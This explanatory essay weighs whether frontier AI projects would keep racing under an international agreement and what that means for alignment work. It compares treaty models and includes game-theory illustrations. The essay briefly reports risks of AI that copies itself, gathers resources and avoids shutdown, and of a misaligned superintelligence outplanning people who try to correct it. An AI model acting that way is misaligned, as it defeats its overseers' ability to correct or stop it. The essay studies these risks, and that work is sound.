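# Would Some AI Projects Race Ahead Even Under an International Agreement, and What Would That Mean for Alignment Work?

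## The argument and what it assumes

Some alignment researchers believe that even under a good international agreement on AI, one or two leading projects would still move quickly toward AI more capable than people. They conclude that anyone who understands the danger should work on making such AI safe rather than on tightening the agreement.

A frontier project is a company, a state or a joint effort with the computing power and staff to build the most capable AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run well-known ones. Computing power, or compute, means both the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system and the chips that supply it. Developers have made much of their progress by training larger models with more compute, so few organizations can afford to compete at the frontier. Inspectors can also count chips, because they are physical objects kept in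 large buildings. For these reasons, proposals for a cooperative regime tend to start with compute. A cooperative regime is any binding international arrangement, led at least by the United States and China, that limits who may develop advanced AI, how fast, or how far.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. This is hard partly because developers train a model by adjusting it until its behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals into it directly. Several different sets of goals can produce the same good behavior while the model is weak and supervised. Seth Herd, a research fellow at the Astera Institute who spent about 23 years modeling human thought with neural networks, compares this to training a dog that will eventually run the world. He writes that it might work, but nobody would want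 to rely on hope.

The worry is greater for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system had goals that conflicted with people's, it could outplan anyone who tried to correct it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists human extinction from misaligned superintelligence among the risks its proposed treaty should prevent, along with geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Some of the people who build frontier systems share at least part of the concern. *The Problem*, an essay that sets out the case for alarm, notes that Anthropic associated the fourth of its AI safety levels with AI that can copy itself, gather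 resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that this level could arrive between 2025 and 2028.

People who have studied the catastrophe for years still disagree about how likely it is. Commenting on *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, Herd put MIRI's estimate of doom at about 99 percent. He noted that researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano, who know the same arguments well, give much lower estimates, and he took the gap as a sign that people in the field probably do not yet know what they are talking about. His own estimate is around 50 percent.

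### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Even under the best plausible cooperative regime, at least one or two frontier projects keep advancing quickly.
2. Those projects build successors of today's language models.
3. Aligning such systems in the time available is not known to be hopeless.
4. Extra effort on that task reduces risk more than the same effort spent on tightening the regime.

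The argument's conclusion is that people who understand the problem should concentrate on aligning AI built on the current path, in which developers scale large language models, train them further by reinforcement learning (training by reward) and run them as agents.

The numbering and the wording are a reconstruction. The pieces lie scattered over Herd's posts, his public profile and a 2025 comment thread, and none of these contains premise 1 in this form. The closest thing to the whole argument is in the thread, under the post *Simulating the rest of the political disagreement*. A commenter there wanted people who already understand the problem to accept that a pause is unlikely and that alignment is "not known to be impossibly hard even on short timelines". Anyone who accepted both, the commenter reasoned, would want to work on aligning AGI that grows out of language models, since that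 looks like the default path. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.)

"A pause is unlikely" is a different claim from premise 1, though. It is a forecast about whether governments will agree to stop, while premise 1 concerns what happens after they have agreed to something. Premise 1 follows from it only if a halt is so improbable that it does not count as a plausible regime, which leaves only regimes that permit some development. One could also defend premise 1 by granting that governments might sign a halt and arguing that somebody would break it. The first defense needs evidence about whether governments would sign, which depends on their interests and fears. The second needs evidence about whether a cheat could succeed, which depends on chips, inspectors and secrecy.

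The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is an obvious test of premise 1. It would halt dangerous advances in AI capability while letting people keep using today's safe applications. If states could adopt and maintain such a halt, premise 1 would be false. In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe complains that certain circles never ask whether this is possible, because they treat the arrival of AGI as an axiom and discuss only when it will come, how disruptive it will be and whether anyone can align it. The complaint is fair against anyone who asserts premise 1 without saying which regimes they have considered.

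Premise 2 is technical, and its term "successors" is broad. Herd does not expect AGI from larger chatbots alone. He compares present language models to people with no episodic memory (memory of their own past experiences) and very little of the executive function that humans use for planning and self-control. He expects developers to add these abilities and thinks the result could soon outsmart people. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, whose author reaffirmed its view with a correction in June 2026, argues instead that language models may keep improving at some things forever but always be bad at others, and that the missing abilities are important enough to keep them from transforming the world. Similarly, each new version of the chess engine Stockfish crushes the last, but no chess engine is going to take over the world. If that is right, a project could race ahead on the current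 path for years without reaching the dangerous system, and alignment work tailored to language models might not apply to the kind of AI that eventually became dangerous. The commenter in the 2025 thread was confident that the first critical attempt at alignment would involve direct descendants of language models, but admitted that the arguments on both sides are complex.

Premise 3 is worded weakly, and a person can accept it while expecting failure. The commenter had studied the arguments for inner misalignment, in which training leaves a system with goals other than the ones its developers were training for. The commenter wrote that these arguments are strong and ought to frighten people, but that they come nowhere near certainty and researchers have barely begun on the most relevant hard problem. The post's author, who thinks a long pause is probably necessary, replied that if nothing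 else will work, "you might as well swing for the pause." The commenter accepted this for anyone confident that nothing else will work. The argument therefore needs premise 3, because without it the near-certainty of a fast project would be a reason to put everything into a halt, however poor the odds.

Premise 4 is the most demanding of the four because it compares two uses of the same hour, and it can be false even if the other three are true. One point in its favor is that few people do alignment work. In a reply to *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a researcher guessed that a few hundred people in all were doing research that deserved to be called direct alignment work, which he thought was fewer than most would suppose but far more than "almost nobody". If he is right, a few dozen more would be a noticeable addition. But this supports premise 4 only if work on agreements is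 less thinly staffed or less productive, and his guess covers only alignment work. On the other side, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary success in restraining AI could make a significant positive difference, though it concedes that the trade-offs are real and could weigh against restraint. An imperfect regime might, for instance, give the remaining projects another year to spend on safety. Someone who believes that can agree that a fast project will survive any treaty and still choose to work on one.

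### How Herd's position developed

Herd started from a different worry in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (August 2024). He supposed that developers succeed in building AGI that follows orders and asked what would happen once many groups had it. Some of these systems could improve themselves. A vicious owner could order an attack while better people were hoping for peace, which could lead to extinction or a permanent dystopia. In a later edit, he wrote that this danger now seemed so obvious that the first group or groups to control AGI would probably attempt a "pivotal act" before the technology spread, even if the act was risky. A pivotal act is a single decisive step that keeps everyone else from building a rival system.

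The post also explains why Herd expects obedient systems. People who run AGI projects like power, and they like their own values somewhat better than the aggregate values of humanity. AI that follows instructions also seems easier to build than AI that holds good values of its own. Herd therefore assumes that at least one project will build an obedient system, and in 2024 he worried that too many might.

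In March 2025, shortly before a deadline for public comment on US AI policy, Herd argued that states will probably pursue AGI once they see it as a route to power, and that they will then try to stop others from getting it. He thought existing US law on the export of militarily useful technology was broad enough to let the government threaten companies with legal action, and he imagined control beginning informally, with a couple of officials visiting each laboratory and asking to follow its progress. The United States and China might race each other, or they might cooperate to keep AGI out of everyone else's hands, much as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. Fewer projects would mean fewer chances of misalignment or misuse, but power could become dangerously concentrated and the race between the remaining states could become more hostile. Herd said he had no expertise in government or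 law, and he left open whether states would act in time and whether it would be good if they did.

This is the nearest Herd comes to giving a reason for premise 1. He considers the realistic regime to be one that states build around their own AGI projects, so at least one fast project survives without anyone cheating, because the regime's sponsors own it.

His profile gives the shortest version of his view. If it were up to him he would "Shut It All Down", but he does not see how anyone could get all of humanity to stop building AGI, so he looks for ways to align the kind that people are building. He hopes, and thinks it fairly likely, that alignment is neither impossibly hard nor so easy that developers under commercial pressure will get it right by themselves. If so, a little advance work by outside researchers could determine whether alignment succeeds. That work would be unnecessary if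 the problem were easier and insufficient if it were much harder, so Premise 4 depends heavily on how wide this middle range of difficulty is.

Herd has become less confident about alignment. In an older version of his profile, he says that people can probably build and align language-model agents, even ones more autonomous and competent than humans, and that such an AGI could probably stay aligned as it grew much smarter than its makers. In the current version, he is optimistic only about systems roughly as autonomous and competent as a person, after which "it gets really dicey". He now calls it "a definite maybe" whether alignment would survive further growth. His estimate of doom is about 50 percent in both versions. He has kept his strategy despite being less hopeful about the technical work behind it, which is consistent as long as his doubts about stopping everyone are at least as large.

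### Why "at least one" matters

Premise 1 requires only that some project continues, so doubting that every project would race is not a reason to reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five frontier projects and each has an independent 80 percent chance of honoring a halt. Although each project would probably comply, the chance that at least one ignores the halt is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The chance that all five ignore it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent.

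The weak assumption in this calculation is that the projects act independently. Under a verified agreement, each party holds back on condition that the others do, and one government can shut down several companies in a day. If the five projects either all continued or all stopped, the chance of at least one continuing would be 20 percent. Much of the disagreement about premise 1 is therefore about how closely an agreement could link its parties' decisions.

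The weak claim may still be enough for the conclusion. Stopping four developers out of five would not make the fifth's system any more aligned, and a single misaligned superintelligence could be fatal.

Herd's own remark, however, supports an even weaker claim. If not all of humanity can be made to stop, somebody will continue, but it need not be a frontier project with the chips and staff to advance quickly. If only a small group continued with a few hundred chips, Herd's statement would be true and premise 1 would be false.

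The argument also needs a reason why development would happen "quickly". In a race, developers hurry because they fear a rival will arrive first. A project whose rivals have verifiably stopped no longer has that motive, though profit or military ambition may still drive it. Herd has himself written that most people who follow the matter believe China had not been racing toward AGI, and that its choice would depend considerably on how it read American intentions. A lone project under inspection might spend years on safety work that a racing one would skip. That would make premise 3 easier to believe but premise 4 harder, because the people who negotiated the regime would have given the project that time.

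A strict regime could also change what the holdout builds. Herd noted in 2025 that states would find AGI harder to control if it could be developed with little compute. If inspectors watch large clusters of chips, anyone determined to continue has a reason to look for methods that need less compute, and those methods may not involve language models. Premises 1 and 2 are easiest to defend together if the agreement openly permits a project on the current path. If the surviving project is hidden, premise 2 needs a separate argument, and outside researchers would also have to hope that the project's team reads and uses their work.

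## What different agreements would permit

Whether a frontier project can continue under an agreement depends first on what the agreement allows, and governments could choose from at least four kinds. Under a nonproliferation bargain, the leading powers keep developing frontier AI while other states agree not to, in return for a share of the benefits. Under a joint project, several states replace their separate efforts with one they run together. A pacing agreement lets development continue, but more slowly and with planned stops. A halt forbids development beyond a stated capability or training size until it is safe to go further.

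Premise 1 is that at least one or two frontier projects keep advancing quickly. This is true by design under a nonproliferation bargain or a joint project, because the states that set these up want a fast project of their own. Under a pacing agreement, projects continue more slowly, so whether the premise holds depends on what "quickly" means. Under a halt, it holds only if a project violates the agreement.

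### A nonproliferation bargain

The usual model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. It separates five states that already had nuclear weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China) from all others, which promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. In return, Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The five also accepted a duty to give up their own weapons, with no deadline.

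Scholars disagree about how much of a trade this was. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races, treats the trade as essential. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building one within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The superpowers began revising their draft in 1967. Negotiators added guarantees of access to civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

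New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* gives a less generous account of those guarantees. Several governments proposed specific duties to hand over information and materials, but the negotiators rejected these proposals, which left Article IV ambiguous. Reviewers for ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, add that the superpowers colluded against proliferation because neither wanted other states, friendly or hostile, to have the bomb. The accounts are compatible, since the superpowers could have wanted the treaty for selfish reasons and still have had to offer other states something to sign it.

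President Kennedy warned in the early 1960s that the number of nuclear states could grow enormously within a decade. Today there are nine, although roughly 40 countries have the means to build the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea signed but later left. Stafford and Trager attribute the limited spread of weapons partly to the treaty and partly to alliances that extended nuclear protection to states without their own weapons. The evidence on civilian nuclear assistance is mixed. Some studies find that states receiving it become more likely to pursue weapons, but one of these also finds that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to start a weapons program.

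Diplomacy around the treaty has deteriorated. Its members last agreed on a final document at their 2010 review conference, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without one. Goodman (2026) writes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the latest deadlock was over Iran. The treaty remains in force, though experts quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) thought its legitimacy had suffered.

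The nuclear powers' behavior is the most relevant part of the record for premise 1. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for most of the Cold War, with the NPT in force for about half of it. They made deep cuts only under separate treaties between themselves, starting with START I in 1991, which allowed each side about 6,000 deployed warheads. The last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. An AI agreement on this model, with the United States and China as the permitted powers, would leave at least two frontier projects in place and would not stop them from racing each other.

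The fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons is also less reassuring for AI than it may seem. Four additional nuclear states in half a century is a good result compared with Kennedy's fears. But Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would impose a halt, consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, and hold that this must not happen even once.

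The two leaders could also strike a similar bargain with each other, and Stafford and Trager use a formal model to work out when it would hold. In the model, two states can do research, and one is ahead. In each period, doing research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. A discovery is worth α per period to a state that holds it alone, or α/2 to each state when both have it. Research sometimes causes accidents that harm both states. Each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being transformative AI, which ends the contest. From then on, the winner gains τ and the other state loses κ in every period.

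Under the bargain, the state that is behind stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the race begins again. The bargain benefits the leader because it is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard because it gets technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting.

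Cash can be a worse reward than technology for a rival that agrees to stay out of the race. A leader that paid cash would pull further ahead with every discovery, and the rival's threat to resume racing might eventually no longer be credible. The leader would then stop paying, and a rival that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the rival close enough to punish a broken promise, although Stafford and Trager also find conditions under which only cash works.

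When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, the bargain holds only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, with ν = 0.4, θ = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, it holds only when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard's chance of winning is good enough that it prefers to race. If the lead is three or more, the leader feels safe enough to refuse. Reducing κ, the penalty for losing, from 4 to 1 makes the bargain impossible at any gap, because the leader no longer fears a race enough to give anything up to avoid it. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of agreement easier to reach.

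The bargain removes the leader's competitor but does not slow the leader, because in the model a state either does research or does not. In the numerical example, the leader has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 4 percent chance of reaching transformative AI in each period, so the average wait is 25 periods with or without the bargain. Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, but they expect a leader without a competitor to feel less pressure to cut corners. If they are right, alignment researchers would get a more careful project but not necessarily more time.

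The laggard's side of the NPT bargain may be the hardest part to apply to AI. The NPT's nuclear powers already had the bomb, so other states were accepting a disadvantage that already existed. A state that agreed to let another build superintelligence first would be giving up a prize that nobody had yet won, and it might depend on the winner's goodwill permanently. Stafford and Trager treat this difference in timing as a simplification that leaves the strategic problem basically the same. But we can't tell from the NPT's history whether civilian benefits would be enough to persuade a state to trust the winner that much.

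### A joint project

Joint AI projects are usually compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member states share the cost of machines that few of them could afford alone. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, has proposed a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian effort. A joint laboratory run by the United States and China would have fewer members and a narrower purpose, which is to put the two countries most likely to race into the same project.

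Whether a CERN for AI would end the race depends on who joins. If it included America's allies but not China, it would be a stronger competitor in the existing race. A US–China laboratory would remove the main rivalry, but other countries would have to accept whatever it built or start their own projects. If every capable state joined and closed its separate efforts, one frontier project would remain. It could move faster than any of the projects it replaced because it would have their combined chips and staff, but the governments on its board would decide its pace.

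An important weakness in the comparison with CERN is that its members gain no military advantage by learning about a particle a month before the others. In a joint AI project, a member might copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, and continue alone. Each partner would also worry that another was keeping a second laboratory at home, so they would need inspectors who could find hidden chips and check how the declared ones were being used.

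The main argument for setting up an inspectorate instead of a joint project is that if inspectors could reliably show that no partner was running a secret project, the partners could keep their own companies and have the inspectors enforce common limits on them. Without that assurance, the partners would still have a reason to cheat even if they shared a laboratory. With an inspectorate, they would also not have to merge rival companies or agree on who runs the joint project. A joint project still has an advantage when governments disagree about how dangerous an experiment is, because their scientists would be looking at the same system and could argue about the danger before anyone ran the experiment.

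Scher and colleagues list a joint global project among the proposed ways to avoid a race. They do not think it is an acceptable plan at present, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI and making the project international would not change that. But they include the creation of a cautious, globally monitored development project among the conditions that might justify ending the halt they propose. A halt could therefore end in a joint project, perhaps decades later, and premise 1 would become true again by agreement.

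### A pacing agreement

The most detailed pacing proposal is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the nonprofit AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries act as the authors think they really would. The AI Futures Project presents the story as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not a listed author, explains the plan's steps in *Introducing Plan A*.

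In the story, the agreement dates from 2029. By then, a series of alarming AI systems has convinced Washington that it is losing control. Washington has also concluded that slowing down alone would hand China the lead. Beijing has similar fears and is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie. The two governments declare their computing infrastructure and stop new training while they negotiate permanent terms. They also take joint control of the supply of new chips and move nearly all existing ones into data centers that the other side can audit. The plan estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

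Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models and sell access to them, but none may exceed a common ceiling on capability, which the United States and China raise together. The companies also have to reveal their research. *total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the plan, says the parties use this openness to decide what to regulate. Everyone can see everyone else's methods, and governments can negotiate bans on the ones they dislike. The companies publish their algorithms but keep the weights of their best models secret, because a covert project could otherwise start from those models.

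In 2035 the parties stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. They keep it inside guarded data centers and use it to work on alignment and other problems. Alexander gives this period about ten years, although the story's dates leave only five before 2040. Once the AI systems are reliably aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people still decide ordinary policy. The move to superintelligence starts soon afterward. Alexander explains that the timing of this move serves the narrative, and that if the AI systems concluded they needed until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long.

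The authors also want the computing power to be destroyed if the agreement fails. In their scenario, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could quickly reach them. Each owner would have a reason to destroy its chips before the other side captured them. Without some arrangement like this, if the agreement failed, both countries could enter a new race with far more computing power than they had when the agreement began.

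Under this plan, whether premise 1 holds depends on the date. Several frontier projects continue under the agreement, and between about 2030 and 2035 they advance quickly by most people's standards. Alexander describes double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth, along with a yearly payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. This pace is slow only compared with the explosion the plan is meant to prevent. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, described the aim as research "where there's progress every year but it's not crazy." From 2035 to 2040, however, the plan bars everyone from building more capable systems, so premise 1 is false for those years if the parties comply.

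The AI 2040 plan fits premise 2 better. Existing companies would build the systems, and Alexander expects the systems of the mid-2030s to be similar enough to current ones that today's alignment techniques might more or less work on them, so researchers who studied the current path would still be useful. The plan would also give them at least ten more years, which counts against premise 4, the claim that their effort would do more good than effort spent on the agreement.

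The plan's authors have several reasons for not choosing the obvious alternative, a permanent stop. They think it would eventually collapse, and the race could then resume in worse conditions. Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow lapsed after about three decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. They also worry that a state could secretly use the remaining 1.5 percent of chips. Alexander reports their estimate that such a state would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until an ordinary university had enough hardware to train a dangerous system. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that advanced AI might help to prevent.

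The historical argument supports a time limit better than it supports this schedule. Arms control lasted three decades, nearly three times the 11 years between the plan's agreement and its restart. If an AI agreement lasted three decades, the parties could stop for 20 years and still have 10 years of the agreement left. An agreement that lasted as long as the Iran deal would have collapsed before the first new training runs had got far. The two precedents differ so much that they are little help in predicting how long an agreement between the United States and China would last.

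The AI Futures Project leaves open the possibility of a longer stop. In the discussion below the plan's announcement, one of its authors called a full halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". A halt looks better to the authors if the agreement is likely to be stable, and also if building more capable AI early on would do little to make later systems safe.

Commenters on the announcement wanted tighter limits. One feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. The plan's author replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter asked what would happen if only Washington and Beijing knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it without the other knowing. A third proposed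 that governments restrict the supply of chips instead of building many new data centers, and accept that algorithms would keep improving. That commenter thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances.

Under a common ceiling, a company gains little by hurrying, because it will have to stop at the same level as its competitors. This removes most of the pressure to race, but some remains. One reason for continuing at all is the fear that a hidden project will get there first, so the lawful projects still have to move at least as fast as they imagine such a project would.

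### A halt

Scher and colleagues propose a much stricter agreement. Article I of their draft prohibits parties from developing superintelligence or allowing activities that materially advance toward it. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, they set their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a training run.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
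|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve, and only with listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from authorized exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the proposed maximum. They set the limits this low because they do not know where the danger begins and wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms.

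The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just below the hardware limit could therefore break the training limit, but only very slowly. How much a covert project could achieve depends on how well inspectors could find larger hidden clusters.

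Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using existing AI. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were free to download. No treaty could recall them, so the proposal restricts further training instead. The agreement's technical body could also authorize exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the United States or China could veto them. A large AI industry could operate under these rules, but it could not lawfully build more capable general-purpose systems.

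Limits on computation would not restrict AI capabilities for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. After four years, the developer could reach a level of capability that would have required about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (3⁴ × 10²⁴) at the start. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

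The draft therefore restricts research as well. It would prohibit work that advances general AI toward superintelligence or that would undermine the inspectors' methods, such as developing ways to train with few chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and want to keep the prohibition narrow. They think the prohibition is practical because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. Governments would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would also confirm that the code used only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

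The pause has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing to stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft agreement therefore provides for export controls on chips, economic sanctions and, if these fail, stronger action to disrupt development outside the agreement.

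No frontier project could lawfully advance under these rules, so premise 1 would hold only if governments refused the halt or somebody evaded it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments currently lack the will to adopt a halt. They also write that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A credible report of a violation could restart the race even if the violator was still far from succeeding.

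### A fast project with no rival

A project can move fast without racing. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the United States and China run a single joint project, every other capable state has joined it or abstained, and inspectors have good evidence that nobody is working in secret. The project's board might still choose to move fast, either to get medical treatments sooner or because its members expect their partnership to fall apart after the next election. Premise 1 would be true, but the project would not be in a race, because its speed would not depend on a rival's.

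This matters for safety because a racing developer that spends six months fixing a worrying flaw may lose the lead to a competitor, perhaps one with a worse system, while the joint project would lose only six months of benefits. Its researchers would therefore have a much better chance of persuading the board to wait. The board could still refuse, since one that badly wants the benefits can ignore a warning as easily as one that fears losing a race.

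Removing the rival also removes a check on the project. Scher and colleagues warn that an aligned superintelligence could give its controllers unrivaled economic, military or technological power, and that on the present course between one and ten people might control it. A joint project would replace a company's executives with a board of government representatives, which might represent more people but could still be small. If the board abused its position, citizens would have no competing project to turn to. The AI 2040 plan is meant to avoid concentrating power in this way by keeping several companies and countries involved. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that spreading power was one of the plan's main aims, alongside slower research and more transparency. However, the plan leaves several capable projects in place, and inspectors have to keep them from racing.

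A halt postpones the question of who will control superintelligence, but it also concentrates some power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralized chips and the monitoring of researchers, though they consider the present course more dangerous. In a joint project, a government that expected to be outvoted on how to use the finished system would have a strong reason to keep its own laboratory, which could restart the race.

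## What "inevitable" could mean here

People who accept premise 1, that at least one or two frontier projects keep advancing quickly under any plausible agreement, often say simply that a race to superintelligence is inevitable. This could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. They may mean that nothing could prevent a race, or that companies and states each have incentives to race even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Some mean only that a race is very probable. A race could also become inevitable because enough people expect it.

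Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* comes closest to claiming that nothing could prevent superintelligence. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, holds that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed civilization's future. In its view, AI agents that fully replace human workers are bound to arrive because they will be so useful, and people can choose only whether to hasten them or wait for others to build them. That choice matters a great deal for premise 1, which is about speed. If a company can hasten the technology by working on it, a treaty that stops the company can delay it. Someone could agree with Mechanize that superintelligence will exist eventually and still expect an agreement to delay it by 30 years. Mechanize also treats economic incentives as unavoidable, although governments routinely change them with taxes, subsidies and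 prison sentences.

Specialists in international security are less fatalistic. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about whether a faster race would make the world more or less stable, but as a group they do not accept that technology alone determines the outcome.

The claim about incentives is more common. Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) describes a camp that wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first, and that typically calls superintelligence "inevitable because of X". X is usually capitalism, China, a lack of regulation or "Moloch", a nickname for competition that leaves all the competitors worse off. Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, is summarizing his opponents' view. Still, everything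 on his list is a reason for somebody to race, and people can sometimes change such reasons.

A commenter on Tegmark's post suggested a more modest version, in which people work on safe superintelligence because stopping the race "seems nearly impossible". Herd makes a similar forecast when he says he does not see how anyone could get all of humanity to stop. Such forecasts often conflate two probabilities. If there is an 80 percent chance that governments never sign a halt, and a 10 percent chance that somebody defeats a halt if they do sign one, the overall chance of a fast project is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Only the 10 percent bears on premise 1, which assumes an agreement.

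The overall figure still matters to anyone deciding whether to prepare for a race. Another commenter in the same discussion thought people should try for global coordination and also invest in safety for worlds where development is rushed. An 82 percent chance of a rushed world would be an excellent reason to make that investment, even if a signed halt would almost certainly work.

### Incentives in a two-player game

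A simple game shows when incentives would make a race unavoidable. Suppose two states each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back, with payoffs invented for illustration.

If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If one races alone and avoids catastrophe, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each gets 2. In a catastrophe everyone gets 0, and r is the chance that racing causes one. A state that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 5(1 − r), and if both race, each has an expected payoff of 2(1 − r).

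With r = 0, a state always does better by racing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states end up with 2, although both could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people seem to have it in mind when they say that incentives make a race inevitable. Even here, a treaty could help if it changed the payoffs. A penalty that reliably reduced a lone racer's payoff by more than 1 would remove its reason to cheat.

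At r = 0.2, racing alone yields 5 × 0.8 = 4, the same as mutual restraint. At this level of danger or above, a state gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can do better by changing its choice alone. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because a state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. In this kind of game, called a trust dilemma, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do.

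How much trust a state needs depends on the danger. Suppose r = 0.4 and the rival holds back with probability q. Holding back then yields 4q on average. Racing yields 3 if the rival holds back and 1.2 if it races too, for an average of 3q + 1.2(1 − q), or 1.2 + 1.8q. Holding back is the better choice if q is greater than 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe (r) | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff to each if both race | How likely the rival's restraint must be for holding back to pay |
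|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | It never pays |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 12% |

States act on their own estimates of r, which may differ. If one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4 and the other puts it at 0.1, the optimistic government expects a payoff of 4.5 from racing alone and will race whatever its rival does. The worried government, knowing this, does better by racing as well. Mutual restraint therefore requires both governments to be worried enough.

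### Why Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known argument that arms control for superintelligence would be unstable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness, he compares the advantage superintelligence would bring to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's weapons were perhaps 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might suffice if AI improved rapidly enough.

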